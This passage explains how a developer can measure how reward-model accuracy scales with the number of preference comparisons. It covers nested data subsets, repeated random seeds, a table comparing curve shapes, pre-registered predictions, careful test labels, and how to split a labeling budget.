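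A developer can run a similar test on their own comparisons. They set aside some prompts for testing and put the rest in random order. They then train a separate reward model on the first sixteenth, eighth, quarter and half of these prompts, and on all of them. Each subset contains the smaller ones, so the differences between results depend less on which prompts each subset happens to include. The four smaller runs together use slightly less compute than the full one.

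All comparisons on the same prompt should stay together, and every subset should have the same mix of data sources. Each run should start from the same language model and complete its own learning-rate schedule. Extra passes over the smaller subsets can show whether the model needed more data or just more training. Repeating the runs with different random orders shows how much the curve varies by chance, and Kaufmann and colleagues used 30 random seeds for this reason.

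Suppose a developer with 40,500 comparisons finds that the last doubling of the data raised accuracy by 1.1 points. The table shows what different curves imply about the earlier results and about collecting eight times as much data.

| Shape of the curve | Rise from 2,531 to 40,500 | Further rise to 324,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log n | 4.4 points | 3.3 points |
| √log n | 4.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Ceiling, with a gap proportional to 1/√n | 8.0 points | 1.7 points |
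| Ceiling, with a gap proportional to 1/n | 16.5 points | 1.0 point |

The smaller runs can easily distinguish logarithmic curves from curves with a ceiling. They probably can't distinguish log n from √log n, but this hardly affects the decision because both predict almost the same benefit. The extra comparisons would cost about $280,000 at a dollar per label, so it matters whether they would add three points or one.

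A good fit to all the points is a weak test, since the developer can choose the curve after seeing them. A stronger test is to fit each curve to the results from subsets of up to a quarter of the data, then write down its predictions for the half and full datasets before training on them. Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula this way.

Predictions become less reliable further from the data, so extending the curve by one or two doublings is much safer than extending it 5,000-fold, as Asghari and colleagues did for their offline baseline. Training loss can also drop suddenly, as it did for the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model after about 12.6 million comparisons. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier results would not have predicted that drop.

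Test labels need more care than training labels. If the same AI judge produces both, accuracy can rise because the reward model is learning the judge's biases. A few thousand carefully checked human comparisons would make a better test, especially if they include responses from the current policy. Separate curves for factual accuracy, safety and open-ended chat can show differences that an average would hide, as the WorldPM results did.

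If a learning curve is flat, the developer can test two uses of the labeling budget before buying more data. A small part of the budget is split equally between labeling new pairs and rechecking existing pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label. Training a reward model on each resulting dataset and comparing them on the same test set shows whether further spending should go to new labels or to correcting existing ones.
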